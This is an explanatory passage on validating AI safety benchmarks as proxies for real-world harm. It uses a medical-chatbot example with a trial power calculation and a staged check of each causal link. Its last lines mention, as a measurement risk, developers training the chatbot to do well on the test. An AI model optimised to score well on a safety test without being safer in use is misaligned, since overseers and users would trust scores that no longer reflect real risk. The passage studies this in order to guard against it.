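Researchers can keep using a familiar measure after it has stopped being useful, because if they switch to a better one they can no longer compare their results with earlier ones. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe how a toxicity benchmark and the automatic scoring tool it depends on became an accepted standard despite well-known biases.

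### Evidence that would justify relying on one

Kaur borrows from medicine the condition that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population that matters. The biology trial illustrates why the population and task matter, since models that did well on written questions gave beginners at most modest help in a laboratory.

The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial. The medical chatbot's makers could give half of their million monthly users the old version and the other half a new one with a failure rate of 0.5%. If people acted on the answers as before, the old version would cause 50 hospital stays a month and the new one 25. But people also go to hospital for other reasons. If 0.8% of users do so in any month, each group would have another 4,000 stays, and chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about 90. To have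 an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the makers would need to run the trial for more than eight years, and both versions would have been replaced long before then.

They could test the links separately instead. They could grade real conversations, as in OpenAI's study, to see whether the test predicts the chatbot's answers. They could then survey users to see whether fewer people act on dangerous answers. If users' behaviour did not change, the numbers would be about 1,000 and 500 a month, a difference large enough to detect even with a partial survey. Doctors could then use existing medical research to estimate how often acting on such advice leads to a hospital stay. All these estimates would have to cover the same kinds of users.

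One successful comparison wouldn't be enough. The test's makers should use the score to predict the results of several later versions of the chatbot before seeing those results, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than assuming no change. They would have to repeat the check once developers start training the chatbot to do well on the test.
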